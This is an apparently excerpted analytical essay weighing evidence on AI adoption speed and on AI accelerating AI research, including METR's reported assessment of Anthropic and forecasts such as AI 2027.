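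They first question how well test scores measure usefulness. An AI system can pass a bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They then point out that organisations are right to adopt AI slowly where mistakes hurt people. One American company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own checks but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it in a hospital. Finding such failures requires testing with patients over time, and even a more capable model would need some of that testing. Finally, they compare AI with electricity, which factories could use well only after they reorganised.

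The slow rise in firms' use and the small rise in software releases both fit this view. ChatGPT's first years fit it less well, since millions of people started using it without any reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a chatbot is different from relying on one, and that the hours people spend using AI are a better measure than the number of users.

A more serious objection is that future AI systems may need less reorganisation than electricity did. A system that could take instructions by email and use the same software as an employee would fit into an office much as a new employee does. Today's systems can't do this reliably. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* observed in March 2025 that they could not dependably do even the work of a remote executive assistant. If they learn to, past delays will be a poor guide to how long AI takes to adopt.

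### AI that speeds up AI research

The other main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. If better models help engineers build still better ones, progress could become too fast for today's trends and delays to be useful guides.

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused this. Its best guess was that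 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and it put the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times.

The result surprised well-informed people. TheZvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, who now expects the explosive phase in 2027 "after all".

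There are three reasons for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR also needs the company's permission for access, which critics described to Mother Jones as a weakness. And the scores again come from tasks that are easy to measure.

The public record shows less of an acceleration. The best score on Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, and Naam says that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they did not settle how much AI contributed. TheZvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could think the pace had barely changed,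 apart from one jump at Mythos. The evidence for a larger change comes from unreleased models, which only Anthropic and the people it gives access to can examine.

Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's progress only doubled. Either most of the extra work did not lead to better models or the employees overestimated the benefit. In a METR trial published in July 2025, experienced programmers thought that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. If the 12-fold figure is roughly right, something other than the employees' work now limits progress, perhaps the computing power needed for experiments. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well.

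AI is probably speeding up AI research, though nobody outside the company can say exactly how much. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which distinguishes progress in methods from adoption. A laboratory that makes two years of progress in one year still has to sell the result to hospitals that need a year to test it. This view would be harder to defend if better systems also shortened testing, retraining and legal work, but the figures for firms' use don't yet show this.

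Judgments of AI 2027 depend on which of its predictions a reviewer checks. TheZvi considers the real world several months ahead of the scenario, because AI is already speeding up research. Naam, checking a different prediction, thinks the scenario overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks that AI can handle.

### What the case adds to the toy argument

Carlini and the writers of December 2022 made the same kind of mistake as the Washington horse dealers of 1900. They described the product accurately but misjudged, or did not consider, how fast it would improve. Language models are a well-documented example of a technology that people called a toy before it became much more capable.

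Counting AI as a success would barely change the odds that a toy-like technology becomes transformative. In the earlier hypothetical example, 8 of 308 such technologies did, or 2.6 per cent. Adding AI makes it 9 of 309, or 2.9 per cent. It is also too early to count AI, since about four-fifths of American firms told the Census Bureau they were not using it.

People discuss these verdicts because the models improved. Few people collect dismissals of the 2010s voice assistants, which owners mostly used for music, timers and the weather. Language models were also unusual toys, since they came from well-funded laboratories and Dixon himself did not count AI as toy-like.

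In December 2022, a forecast based on a measured trend would have been more useful than the word "toy", but it would still have been too low. If the time horizon had started at ChatGPT's 30 seconds and doubled every 196 days, it would have reached about 24 minutes by November 2025. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, about 13 times as long. Even that forecast uses a growth rate from later data, because METR did not publish its first time horizons until March 2025.
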